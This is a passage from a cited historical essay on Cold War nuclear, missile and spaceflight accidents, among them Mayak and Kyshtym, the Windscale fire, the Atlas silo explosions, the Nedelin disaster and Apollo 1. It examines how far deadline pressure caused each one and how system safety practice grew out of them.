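Mayak's radiochemical plant produced far more liquid waste than it could store. Its operators kept the most radioactive part in tanks and released much of the rest into the Techa, a small river that people downstream used for drinking, washing, fishing and watering their gardens. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* puts the total from 1949 to 1956 at over 100 petabecquerels, or about 2.7 million curies, each equal to the radioactivity of one gram of radium. About 98 percent of it entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. Kuznetsov writes in *Засекреченная болезнь* ("The Classified Disease") that there was practically no control over the discharges until July 1951.

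In the summer of 1951 a survey team found heavy contamination. The worst-affected village was Metlino, seven kilometers downstream, with 1,200 inhabitants. At places on its riverbank, a person would have received a plant worker's permitted annual dose in about six hours. Villagers there eventually received an average of 1,400 millisieverts each. That September the operators began diverting the waste into Lake Karachay, which had no outlet. This protected the river, but in 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, wind carried radioactive dust from the exposed lake bed over an area with about 41,000 inhabitants.

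Nobody had warned the people along the Techa. Officials took from 1953 to 1960 to fence off the floodplain, provide wells and move about 7,500 people away. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in 940 villagers without telling them what had caused it. Kossenko and colleagues later questioned how certain these diagnoses were, because other diseases cause many of the same symptoms. The evidence on leukemia is firmer. Cochran and colleagues cite a study of 28,100 exposed residents that found 37 cases, when 14 to 23 would have been expected.

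### The Kyshtym explosion

The accident of September 29, 1957, is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town shown on maps, because Mayak's own city was secret. It began in a waste storage facility that had opened in 1953. Steel tanks, each holding 300 cubic meters of highly radioactive waste, stood in a concrete trench about eight meters underground. Radioactive decay heated the waste, so water flowed around the tanks to cool them.

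Cochran and colleagues describe how this arrangement failed. Some of the instruments that monitored the tanks broke, and the radiation in the trench was too intense for anyone to repair them. As liquid evaporated, the tanks became lighter and floated upward, which broke the seals on their pipes and let waste into the cooling water. The plant could not treat that much contaminated water, so the operators cooled the tanks only at intervals. Then the cooling failed on one unmonitored tank. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that the fault went unrepaired for a considerable time.

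The waste in that tank dried out, leaving nitrate and acetate salts, which are explosive together because the nitrates supply oxygen for the acetates to burn. At about 350 °C the mixture exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT, throwing a meter-thick concrete lid some 25 meters. The tank held about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) estimate that a tenth of this spread beyond the site. It contaminated about 23,000 square kilometers, which contained 217 towns and villages and 270,000 inhabitants.

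Officials evacuated the roughly 1,100 people in the three worst-hit villages, but only after seven to ten days. They moved another 6,500 people about eight months later. For the first three to six months, those people had eaten contaminated food without restriction. In all, about 10,700 people had to leave. A later study of the first three villages found no excess of cancers, but the group was too small to reveal a moderate increase. The Soviet government did not admit to the explosion until June 1989. Even then, the official news agency said that there had been no casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

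This failure developed slowly. The operators knew that they had lost their instruments and that the tanks were leaking, and they responded by reducing the cooling. No single deadline explains the choice, since the first Soviet bomb had come eight years earlier. But the design left no way to reach a broken gauge, and the treatment plant was too small for its job.

### Windscale's air-cooled reactors

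British engineers first considered copying Hanford, which used river water to cool its reactors. Water absorbs some neutrons, so if the flow stopped, the chain reaction would speed up just as the cooling disappeared. The Americans therefore kept such reactors far from towns, but crowded Britain had almost no suitable site. The British chose air cooling partly because it removed this danger. It also saved time. Air cooling was simple to build, and La Radioactivité's *Windscale accident* describes it as the shortest route to plutonium.

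Each of Windscale's two reactors, or "piles", was a block of about 2,000 tons of graphite with 3,440 horizontal fuel channels. Workers pushed uranium rods, sealed in finned aluminum cans, into the front of the block. Fans cooled the cans by blowing air through the channels and up a chimney about 125 meters high. When the fuel was ready, workers pushed it out of the back into water. The air passed through only once, so anything that leaked from a can went straight toward the chimney. Leaks were a real possibility. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) recounts that fuel sometimes got stuck in the channels and cans broke open after leaving the reactor. If the uranium or graphite caught fire, the cooling system would supply it with oxygen.

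Graphite created a less obvious hazard. Neutrons knock its carbon atoms out of position, and each displaced atom holds extra energy, like a stretched spring. When the graphite warms up, atoms slip back and release this energy as heat, which frees more atoms. If a gram of graphite has stored 300 joules and takes 1.2 joules to warm by 1 °C, releasing all the stored energy at once would heat it by 300 ÷ 1.2 = 250 °C. In graphite that runs hot, much of this damage heals during operation, but Windscale's graphite ran fairly cool, so the energy accumulated.

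Operators discovered this in 1952, when the graphite unexpectedly heated up. From then on they released the energy deliberately, in a procedure called annealing. They stopped the main fans, ran the reactor at low power until the graphite began to heat itself, then shut the reactor down and let the release spread through the block. Annealing usually worked, but it meant heating a reactor with reduced cooling, and nobody fully understood how the graphite would behave.

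### The hydrogen bomb deadline and the fire

In 1954 the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. It wanted to test one before an international ban could prevent it, and Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, hoped that success would persuade the Americans to share their secrets again. The program needed more plutonium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but Windscale's piles had been designed to make only plutonium.

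To make tritium, the staff put cartridges of lithium-magnesium alloy into the piles. Both metals burn easily. They also absorb neutrons, so the staff switched to slightly enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. Later cartridges held more of the alloy, with less metal to protect it. Managers also allowed longer intervals between anneals, which kept the piles producing but let more energy build up in the graphite. The people who wanted the output also decided what was safe, so none of these changes required a formal waiver.

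Only a small fraction of the channels had thermometers. Engineers had placed these where the pile was hottest in normal operation, but other places were hottest during an anneal. The operators also had no detailed manual for annealing and relied on brief notes and their own experience.

On October 7, 1957, operators began an anneal in Pile No. 1. By the next morning, most of the readings suggested that the release of stored energy was dying out, so they heated the pile a second time. At least one cartridge burst and began to burn, probably where no thermometer could detect it. On October 10, instruments in the chimney showed rising radioactivity. The staff increased the flow of air to cool the pile, which fed the fire. The heat had jammed the scanner for burst cartridges, so they could not use it to locate the damage. Finally, workers opened an inspection hole and saw fuel glowing red, with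 about 150 channels on fire.

Workers pushed out the fuel around the fire, some of it with scaffolding poles, to stop the fire from spreading. Carbon dioxide did not put it out. On the morning of October 11 they pumped in water, knowing that water on burning metal could release hydrogen and cause an explosion. There was no explosion, and the fire died down when Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, had the air turned off.

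### Cockcroft's filters

Filters that were not in the original design kept most of the dust from the fire inside the chimney. The idea came from Terence Price, a physicist at Harwell, the government's nuclear research laboratory. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Price had calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and spread radioactive material through the chimney. He was told that two tons of air went up the chimney every second and that no one could filter that much. Price took his worries to a senior colleague, who passed them on to Harwell's director, John Cockcroft. After a trip to the United States, Cockcroft insisted on filters.

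By then the chimneys were well advanced, so builders had to put the filters at the top instead of at the base, where they would have been easier to install and maintain. The staff of Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of construction, called them "Cockcroft's follies". The filters were installed because Cockcroft, a famous scientist outside the construction team, believed Price, a junior one. Price had no power to demand them, and no rule obliged Hinton to listen to him.

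The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Windscale from nuclear pioneer to decommissioning landmark* estimates that the filters caught 95 percent of the radioactive dust. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* estimates that they caught roughly 90 percent of the escaping material. At those rates, 10 to 20 times as much dust would have escaped without the filters. That multiple does not apply to gases and vapors, which pass through a dust filter more easily. Much of the iodine, the main danger to children who drank local milk, escaped.

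A 2007 reassessment doubled the earlier estimate of the release and added several dozen cancers to the expected toll, according to Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007). One common estimate is about 100 long-term deaths, although studies of people's actual health suggest fewer.

### The Penney inquiry

The government ordered no evacuation but banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Within a week of the fire, the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, appointed a committee of inquiry under William Penney. Penney directed Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, which was Windscale's main customer. According to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the committee sat for nine days, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits.

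Penney's committee was fairly frank despite this arrangement. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, but it also blamed poor instruments, a lack of written instructions and unclear responsibilities within the organization. It praised the men who had fought the fire.

Macmillan did not publish the report because he feared that it would damage confidence in British competence while he was trying to persuade Congress to resume nuclear cooperation, which it did in 1958. In November 1957 the government released a shorter account that put more weight on the operators' errors of judgment. The full text remained secret until 1988, so the public learned much more about the operators' mistake than about the managers' failure to give them enough thermometers. In 1959 Parliament created an independent inspectorate for nuclear reactors, but left the Atomic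 Energy Authority's own sites outside its licensing system.

### How much of the harm came from haste

Differences in official dose limits explain almost none of the gap in exposure between Mayak and the American and British plants. Hanford's wartime limit was one millisievert a day, the same as Mayak's from 1948. Yet Mayak's workers accumulated substantially higher doses than Hanford's, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, and inhaled far more plutonium than American or British workers in similar jobs. The highest dose anyone received fighting the Windscale fire was about 47 millisieverts. The average worker at Mayak's first reactor plant received twenty times as much in 1949.

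Hanford was built faster than Mayak, so haste cannot explain most of this gap. Hanford's first reactor started about a year and a half after construction began at the site, against more than two and a half years at Mayak. The Americans had more money, more uranium and an experienced chemical company that insisted on wide margins. Mayak's output did not depend on such high doses either. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* dates the start of the last of its five graphite reactors to September 1952, and doses fell sharply soon afterward. Some of the early exposure came from ignorance and some from scarcity, as when workers salvaged the fuel in 1949. But managers treated workers as expendable when they knowingly let the average worker exceed the dose limit threefold.

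Siting depended largely on geography and on who lived nearby. The US Army removed the residents of a large area around Hanford. Britain had no comparable space, and the village of Seascale was only about three kilometers from the piles. The Soviet Union had plenty of land, but left Metlino's residents there for years after learning how contaminated it had become.

The hurry did more damage in the handling of waste, including at Hanford. Its managers stored the most radioactive liquid in underground tanks, dozens of which later leaked. In 1945 they also processed fuel soon after it left the reactors, to get plutonium quickly. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting another 56 days would have cut it by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. By the end of 1947, Hanford had released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine, many times more than the Windscale fire, and the managers had told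 nobody downwind. On the Techa, the rush for plutonium probably explains why the operators started the plant without enough waste storage, but not why they let people go on drinking the water. Warning them would not have delayed the bombs, but it would have revealed the plant.

Of these harms, the Windscale fire has the clearest link to a deadline. The tritium cartridges, the enriched fuel and the longer gaps between anneals all served the hydrogen bomb program, and fitting more thermometers would have interrupted production. But the graphite had already surprised the operators in 1952, before that deadline existed. Pile No. 1 never ran again after the fire, and Britain tested its first successful hydrogen bomb four weeks later, on November 8, 1957.

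## The first ballistic missiles, 1954–1965

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union hurried to build intercontinental ballistic missiles, rockets that could carry a hydrogen bomb from one country to the other. American officials had intelligence reports that the Soviets led in long-range missiles. On May 14, 1954, according to Neufeld (1990), General Thomas White gave the Atlas missile the Air Force's highest development priority and ordered staff to speed up the work as much as technology would allow. No prototype had flown yet. The next year, the Air Force hired a second company to build the Titan, a missile with a sturdier frame, in case the Atlas failed.

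### Bases before missiles

The Air Force's missile division ran development, production, testing and the first deployment at the same time. This approach, called concurrency, was not new, but the U.S. Space Force's official history says no military development program had used it on this scale. From October 1954 the managers kept a calendar of "decision dates" so that each component, test site and trained crew would be ready in time for the next step.

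As a result, the Air Force was preparing bases before it had missiles that worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* lists the dates. In November 1956 the Air Force planned to deploy four Atlas and four Titan squadrons by March 1961, and the defense secretary approved a site in California for the first base. The first three launches of the Thor, a shorter-range missile in the same program, failed between January and May 1957. Six days after the third failure, officials approved a second base, in Wyoming. Five Atlas missiles in a row exploded at Cape Canaveral, the last one six months before the Atlas was due to enter service. The Air Force declared the Atlas operational in September 1959, during the alarm over a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

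The Thor program went beyond overlap and flew missiles before a basic ground test called a captive test, in which engineers fire a complete missile's engines while it is fixed to the ground. The Air Force had planned to start flights two months after the first captive test, a schedule it called "maximum risk". It then scheduled the flights seven months earlier, while the test stands ran ten months late, partly because of a dispute over who would pay for them. GAO's *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) reports that flights started 16 months before captive tests. The Army captive-tested each of its Jupiters, which were similar missiles, before flying it and had better results. Jupiters also flew within a month of reaching Cape Canaveral, while Thors spent an average of four months there being modified. Flying before the ground test may therefore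 have saved little time.

The two services also responded differently to a faulty fuel pump, which caused eight missiles to fail in flight. The Army halted Jupiter flights in February 1958, resumed them in May and had no more pump failures. The Air Force kept flying its missiles. That May it ordered better parts for new engines, but it recalled finished missiles only after two more failures. GAO concluded that the Air Force could have saved one Atlas and one Thor without delaying its tests. But the auditors had little power to enforce such lessons, since the Air Force would not show them its progress reviews.

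### Explosions in the silos

The Atlas F and Titan I missiles were kept in underground silos to protect them from attack. Their kerosene fuel stayed on board, but the liquid oxygen needed to burn it boils at −297 °F, so crews had to wait until just before launch to load it. An elevator then lifted the full missile more than a hundred feet to the surface. Oxygen that leaked inside a silo could collect there and turn a spark into a violent fire.

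Crews removed the Atlas's warhead and practiced every step except the launch. Between June 1963 and May 1964, four of these exercises ended in explosions that each destroyed an Atlas F and its silo. Simpson (2006) describes them in *LOX and RP-1*, drawing largely on Senate hearings.

| Date and site | What happened | Main cause, according to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 1963, Walker site 1, New Mexico | Fire broke out as oxygen drained from the missile | Contaminated oxygen or a broken bolt in a filter |
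| February 13, 1964, Walker site 5 | Fuel leaked, and an overheated diesel engine ignited the vapor | The commander had cut power to the cooling pumps and exhaust fan; wiring and a fuel drain were badly designed |
| March 9, 1964, Walker site 2 | The elevator stuck, its cables broke and the full missile dropped three feet | The crew had kept a pressure valve closed |
| May 14, 1964, Altus site 6, Oklahoma | Oxygen leaked during loading, and the fire spray failed | Probably a misaligned oxygen pipe |

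The Air Force had only 71 of these missiles, so it lost about one in 18 within a year. Nobody was hurt. The crews worked in a separate control center, watched the silo through television cameras and pulled technicians out when the oxygen level rose.

Concurrency contributed to these losses but does not fully explain them. Crews were finding faults at working bases that a slower program might have found at a test site. The silo at Altus had just finished a major upgrade meant to correct early shortcomings. Site 2 at Walker had failed all seven of its previous exercises. But two of the explosions also followed bad decisions by people on duty, which more testing might not have prevented.

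An earlier accident was more clearly a design failure. A Titan I exploded at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when the elevator lowering it back into its silo dropped it. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) quotes an Air Force manual on what appears to be the same accident. According to the manual, the designers planned the elevator's counterweights for raising a full missile and did not consider that a crew might need to lower one. The manual also describes a test that managers continued against a safety engineer's advice, despite high oxygen levels, until a fire destroyed the missile.

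The deadliest silo accident was a fire that killed 53 civilian workers in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, on August 9, 1965. Investigators concluded that a welder had damaged a high-pressure hydraulic line and ignited the fluid. A survivor named Lay testified that nobody had been welding on that level and blamed an electrical fault (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Missile silo fire killed 53*, 2015). Lay also remembered a sign at the site that read "206 days without an accident". The missile did not explode, and the fire soon went out for lack of oxygen, but thick smoke filled the silo, and some of the men trying to escape jammed a narrow passage. Fifty-two people suffocated, and the welder reportedly drowned in hydraulic fluid.

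By then the Titan II was in service, so the rush to deploy the first missiles is a weak explanation for the Searcy deaths. The more immediate problem was that dozens of people were working in a deep, enclosed space they could not leave quickly.

### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet Union's worst missile accident happened on a launch pad at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, on October 24, 1960. The missile, the R-16, was new and could be made ready much faster than its Soviet predecessor. Mikhail Yangel, its chief designer, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, wanted its first flight to succeed before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on November 7. Nedelin also chaired the commission overseeing the tests, and the officers who were supposed to enforce safety rules at the pad served under him.

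RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* uses documents and witnesses' accounts to reconstruct what followed. Workers fueled the rocket on October 23. Everyone not needed should then have left, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The propellants were poisonous and corrosive, and ignited on contact with each other. One was leaking at more than 140 drops a minute. Managers decided the leak was acceptable and assigned people to contain it.

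That evening, technicians sent a command to burst the second-stage membranes that kept propellant out of the engine lines. Because of a fault in the control panel, the command burst membranes in the first stage instead. The rocket could now remain fueled for only about two days. Minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of one engine went off by themselves, and a unit that distributed electric power failed.

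The team had no procedure for draining the rocket, and the corrosive propellants would have made it unusable for another attempt. Preparing a replacement would have taken at least a month, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. The head of the test range, Konstantin Gerchik, later said his team had proposed draining the rocket anyway, but the proposal was rejected. Workers replaced the failed parts while the rocket was still full of propellant.

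The next day, Nedelin received at least two calls from Moscow asking when the missile would fly. After another half-hour delay, he left the viewing area, 800 meters from the rocket, and sat down within 20 meters of it. Other officials followed him. To save time, technicians ran several tests at once. An engineer with a needed wiring diagram reportedly could not get permission to enter the pad.

The rocket's systems were activated in order by a switch called a sequencer, which technicians had left in its post-launch position after a test. At 6:45 p.m., about half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset it to zero. On its way back, the switch sent a command to open the valve that started the second-stage engine. This would have been harmless if the rocket's batteries had been off or the second-stage membranes intact, but the team had already connected the batteries and burst the membranes,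 so the engine fired into the full tanks of the stage below.

About 250 people were near the rocket. Nedelin died, but Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette. The first official list named 74 dead and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies, raising the total to 92. Air & Space Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) puts the toll at nearly 100.

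An investigating commission under Leonid Brezhnev blamed the design of the control system and the managers' overconfidence. It called for more tests and a safer launch sequence, but also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days so that flights could resume in November. Brezhnev punished nobody, reportedly saying that the guilty had already been punished.

Almost nobody outside the program could learn from the accident. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in an airplane crash, and officials told other victims' families to say the same. Doctors learned which chemical had poisoned their patients only after demanding the information several times. An American satellite photographed the damaged pad that November, according to The Space Review, but the image could not show the faulty switch. One émigré thought the rocket had been meant for the Moon. The Soviet press did not publish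 the real story until 1989.

American engineers also struggled to share what they learned, and secrecy was only part of the reason. The U.S. Air Force's missile safety staff wrote that the large number of companies and the pace of change made it extremely difficult to exchange information about faults in time.

### From "fly-fix-fly" to system safety

The Air Force had long improved its aircraft by flying them, investigating crashes and fixing the causes, which engineers called "fly-fix-fly." It usually blamed crashes on the pilot. Missiles had no pilots, and a single accident could destroy a silo or involve a nuclear weapon. In the Atlas and Titan programs, each engineer was responsible for the safety of his own part, so nobody was responsible for dangers that arose from interactions between parts.

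System safety is the practice of finding hazards in a design and removing or controlling them before anyone builds it. It covers the whole system, including its operators, so it differs from making each part more reliable. In the third Atlas F explosion, for example, a valve opened as designed when the pressure in the oxygen tank exceeded 30 pounds per square inch, and the escaping liquid was so cold that it broke the elevator's cables.

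The Air Force began its system safety work before the four Atlas F silo explosions that Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, presents as a main reason for the new discipline. According to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), the missile division opened a system safety office in July 1960, issued its first system safety specification in 1962, and that autumn made system safety a contract requirement for Minuteman, the solid-fueled successor to Atlas. The first of the four explosions came the following June. Earlier missile failures and aircraft crashes must have started the change, and the silo explosions added support for it.

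Under the 1962 specification, engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard through design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on special procedures last. The Atlas F had oxygen alarms, and after the second explosion the Air Force added a valve to stop fuel leaks and told crews to drain the fuel line before each exercise. Minuteman's solid fuel was a better solution because it eliminated the liquid oxygen.

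### A fault tree for an accidental launch

Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in a 1962 study of Minuteman's launch controls. The analyst starts with an accident and works backward through everything that could cause it. An "OR" joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "AND" joins them when they must occur together. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND if the causes are independent, and can add the probabilities at an OR if they are small.

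Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for a later version of Minuteman, uses an accidental launch as its example. It defines this as at least the removal of the silo's cover and the ignition of the first stage. Three branches lead to it, joined by an OR:

- A false command starts the final launch sequence, which cannot be reversed.
- Random failures remove the cover and ignite the engine without any command.
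- A false signal starts the sequence partway through, after random failures have already completed the earlier steps.

The analysts then divide each branch until they reach faults whose probability they can estimate, such as a safety switch stuck closed. They also have to consider whether anyone would notice the fault in time. Under Boeing's rules, analysts treated a fault as present for 48 hours if normal maintenance would detect and repair it, and for the whole interval between maintenance checks if no monitor could detect it.

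As an example with invented numbers, suppose a launch requires both a stuck switch and a false command, and each fault occurs on average once in 100,000 hours. If monitors detect both faults and each lasts about 48 hours, each is present for 48 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00048 of the time. The chance of finding both at a given moment is 0.00048², or about one in 4.3 million. Now suppose nobody monitors the switch and a crew checks it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The switch then counts as stuck for 0.0876 of the time, and the combined chance rises to 0.0876 × 0.00048, or about one in 24,000. A monitor on that switch would make the accident about 180 times less likely, and adding it during design costs much less than adding it to hundreds of finished silos.

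The same reasoning applies to the R-16, whose second stage could fire early only if the batteries were connected, the membranes had burst and the valve opened. The team had deliberately connected the batteries and burst the membranes while people were still at the pad, which left only the valve to prevent an early firing. Requiring all three conditions therefore gave less protection than it would have if they were independent faults.

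Boeing's method had a similar weakness because it assumed that failures were random and that workers had connected and operated the missile properly. But the Air Force manual that Leveson quotes attributes earlier launch failures to reversed plugs, skipped steps and managers who went ahead to stay on schedule. According to an account on the military forum RallyPoint, an airman with a screwdriver caused a short circuit in a Minuteman silo in December 1964. The resulting explosion knocked the section containing the nuclear warhead off the missile, and the section fell 75 feet.

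Fault trees forced companies to examine the connections between their products. Seven contractors had to analyze their own equipment and meet every month, and one of them combined the results. The contractors could recommend changes, but the Air Force made the decisions.

### A military standard and its cost

The Air Force extended its missile specification to aircraft, space and electronic systems in 1963. The original rules had covered a missile only up to its installation and checkout. A revision in June 1966, ten months after the Searcy fire, added modernization and refitting, though the handbook does not connect the revision to the fire. In 1969 the Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882, which applied to all the services and covered a system's whole life. NASA had already adopted similar methods after the Apollo 1 fire.

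The evidence on whether system safety slowed later programs is indirect. Minuteman entered service in early 1963, only months after the contract requirement. Engineers had done most of the original design before the requirement, so the program's speed is weak evidence about the effect of the new rules. Staffing and cost figures are more useful. The handbook estimates that most programs needed one or two system safety specialists in the government office and four or five at the contractor. For the F-14 fighter, the contractor's system safety work cost about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one airplane at the time of the estimate.

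The F-14 also had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 9.52 for the older F-4, which had no formal system safety program. According to the handbook, however, newer technology and different operating conditions may explain much of this gap. Early analysis also did not catch every problem, and the Navy spent at least $110 million on 66 safety changes to the F-14 between 1973 and 1982.

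These figures suggest that system safety caused little delay, because a small staff could work alongside the designers and prevent some expensive repairs. It also had limited power to cause delay. One of the handbook's founding principles is that safety "competes with other disciplines; it does not override them". A safety engineer could show a program manager that a design was dangerous, but the manager could still accept the risk.

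## Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 in the race to the Moon

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first person into orbit a month earlier, and it approved its own landing program in 1964. Both countries lost crews in 1967 while preparing new spacecraft. On January 27, three American astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on a launch pad in Florida. On April 24, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his spacecraft's parachutes failed. Neither country launched another crew until October 1968, and only the United States went on to land people on the Moon.

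### A cabin full of oxygen

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were preparing for the first crewed Apollo flight, due in February 1967. In space, their cabin would contain pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, about a third of normal air pressure. Low pressure allowed thin, light walls, and one gas needed simpler equipment than two. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, also notes that a fault in a mixed oxygen and nitrogen supply could let in too much nitrogen without anyone detecting it, and the crew would fall asleep and die.

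On the ground, technicians filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, keeping the pressure inside higher than outside so that they could check for leaks. In air at sea level, oxygen accounts for 21 percent of the 14.7 pounds per square inch, or about 3.1. The cabin therefore held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of air, and more than three times as much as it would in orbit. In those conditions many fabrics and foams burn violently, including some sold as flameproof.

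Apollo 1's hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. Pressure inside the cabin held it shut, and a fire would raise the pressure. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch like those on its earlier spacecraft but worried that it might open by accident in space. NASA also left out a fire extinguisher, partly because the fumes could harm the crew. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the designers made both choices partly because they aimed to eliminate every source of ignition.

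The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* describes evidence of several electrical arcs in Apollo 1. The fire most probably began with an arc near the floor, where wiring ran to the equipment that controlled the cabin's atmosphere. The board found faults in the design, installation and inspection of the wiring. Nearby pipes carried corrosive, flammable coolant, and their joints often leaked.

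At 6:31 p.m., five and a half hours after the crew climbed in, one of them reported a fire. About 15 seconds later the pressure burst the cabin. The men soon lost consciousness and died from breathing toxic gases. Workers took about five minutes to get the hatches off. The first firefighters arrived after nine minutes and the first doctor after twelve.

### Why the test did not count as hazardous

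NASA reserved the label "hazardous" for tests with fuel, high-pressure tanks, explosives or vacuum chambers, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. The Apollo 1 test was not labeled hazardous because it ran the spacecraft on its own power atop an unfueled rocket. The same spacecraft had already run for longer in a vacuum chamber without a fire, which reassured people.

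Other safeguards depended on the "hazardous" label. Without it, no fire or medical team stood by, and nobody had planned how to rescue a crew from a burning cabin. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* notes that the launch center's plans for hazardous tests already included many of the missing precautions.

Specialists had described the danger. In a 1964 study for NASA, Emmanuel Roth warned against putting combustible materials in the command module, which held the crew. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at the module's builder, North American Aviation, wrote that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad". Oxygen fires broke out at several American test sites between 1964 and 1966. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo spacecraft, about fires on the ground. But most of NASA's own studies had looked at fires in space.

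The only explanation the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences could find for the oversight was that NASA had become complacent after using pure oxygen safely throughout its two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini. The astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the review board, said he would not have been afraid to enter the cabin that day.

Other warnings concerned the contractor, North American. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, led a review of the company because its work was late and over budget. His team's notes, reproduced in NASA's *Phillips Report*, describe poor workmanship, late and incorrect engineering instructions, and hardware that left the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. NASA's inspectors were catching many defects that the company's own inspectors had missed. Phillips told the company's president that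 he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance".

NASA later testified that these problems had not led to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure. They did not allege a causal link, but pointed out that the Apollo 1 module had been on the production line during the review and that nobody had identified the exact source of ignition. The company's habits had not changed enough by August 1966, when the module reached Florida with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and another 623 orders followed. Still, Paige's warning is better evidence that NASA missed a chance to prevent a fire, because Phillips's complaints were about management and quality.

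Thomas Baron, an inspector at North American, also complained of poor workmanship and broken rules. NASA officials interviewed him in December 1966 and passed his complaints to the company, which dismissed him three weeks before the fire. Baron had little documentation and relied heavily on hearsay, but some company officials later testified that about half of his charges were well founded.

### What the review board found

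NASA appointed the review board on the day of the fire. Six of its eight members worked for the agency, and critics objected that NASA was investigating itself. The inquiry was still thorough. About 1,500 people supported it, technicians dismantled a nearly identical spacecraft for comparison, and engineers reproduced the fire in a full-scale model. The board delivered almost 3,000 pages in about ten weeks.

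The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and criticized both NASA and North American. It also found signs of hurry in the paperwork. Staff had received 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the test and four more that morning. The board concluded that these revisions had not contributed to the accident. But managers had also begun the test on an oral agreement, without completing and signing the required list of conditions. They did not call this a waiver, but it skipped a step at which someone could have refused to proceed.

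North American admitted to a different mistake. It had tested materials for flammability one at a time, without considering how they would burn together inside the cabin. The Air Force had developed system safety to catch this kind of danger in missiles.

James Webb, NASA's administrator, gave the most direct evidence that the schedule had affected safety. In November 1967 he told senators that the redesigned module included some improvements that NASA had known about before the fire but could not have made "without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the example of removing flammable material. NASA put off that change partly out of complacency, but also because of the deadline.

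### Twenty months without a crew

NASA moved all crewed flights to a newer version of the command module, which already had some of the improvements the board wanted. Engineers gave it a hatch that opened outward in seconds, covered and rerouted wiring, and removed most of the flammable material. They also burned full-scale models of the cabin to test the new design.

These fire tests led NASA to use 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen on the launch pad, at 16.2 pounds per square inch. The oxygen alone still had a pressure of 9.7 pounds per square inch, about three times that in ordinary air but well below the 16.7 of the Apollo 1 test. The astronauts breathed pure oxygen through their suits while the cabin slowly changed to pure oxygen after launch. NASA kept the pure oxygen atmosphere in space, where tests suggested a fire would spread more slowly.

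In late 1967, managers decided to leave most of the 23 meters of possibly flammable cable in the first module due to carry a crew, because replacing it could damage other wiring. The decision was reasonable, since both options carried risks. But when a member of the new materials review board questioned it, George Low, who had replaced Shea, replied that the board could only make recommendations.

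Rice (1975) explains in *Apollo Experience Report* that before the fire, the spacecraft center in Houston had a Flight Safety Office that reported to the center's director, but its small staff could only advise and had lost track of the growing program. After the fire, NASA moved most of the center's safety staff into this office and hired experienced engineers to support it. The office reviewed every mission and tracked each hazard until someone fixed it or both the safety office and the program office accepted the risk. NASA also set up flight safety offices independent of the program at headquarters and its other centers. Congress ordered NASA to create an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, to advise on hazards.

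Work on the rest of Apollo continued. The lunar module, which would land on the Moon, had been behind schedule before the fire, and making it less flammable added only three or four months. The Saturn V rocket, the computers and the flight simulators needed time too. NASA flew the first Saturn V in November 1967 and tested a lunar module in orbit in January 1968, both without a crew. The next crew flew on Apollo 7 in October 1968, about 20 months after Grissom's planned launch.

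The pause therefore set the program back less than its length suggests. By May 1967 NASA's cost estimate for the whole program had risen by $472 million, or about 2 percent, mostly because of the longer launch schedule. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, five months before the deadline. If the lunar module and the rocket had been ready in early 1967, the same pause might have pushed the landing past the deadline.

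### Testing everything at once, and going early

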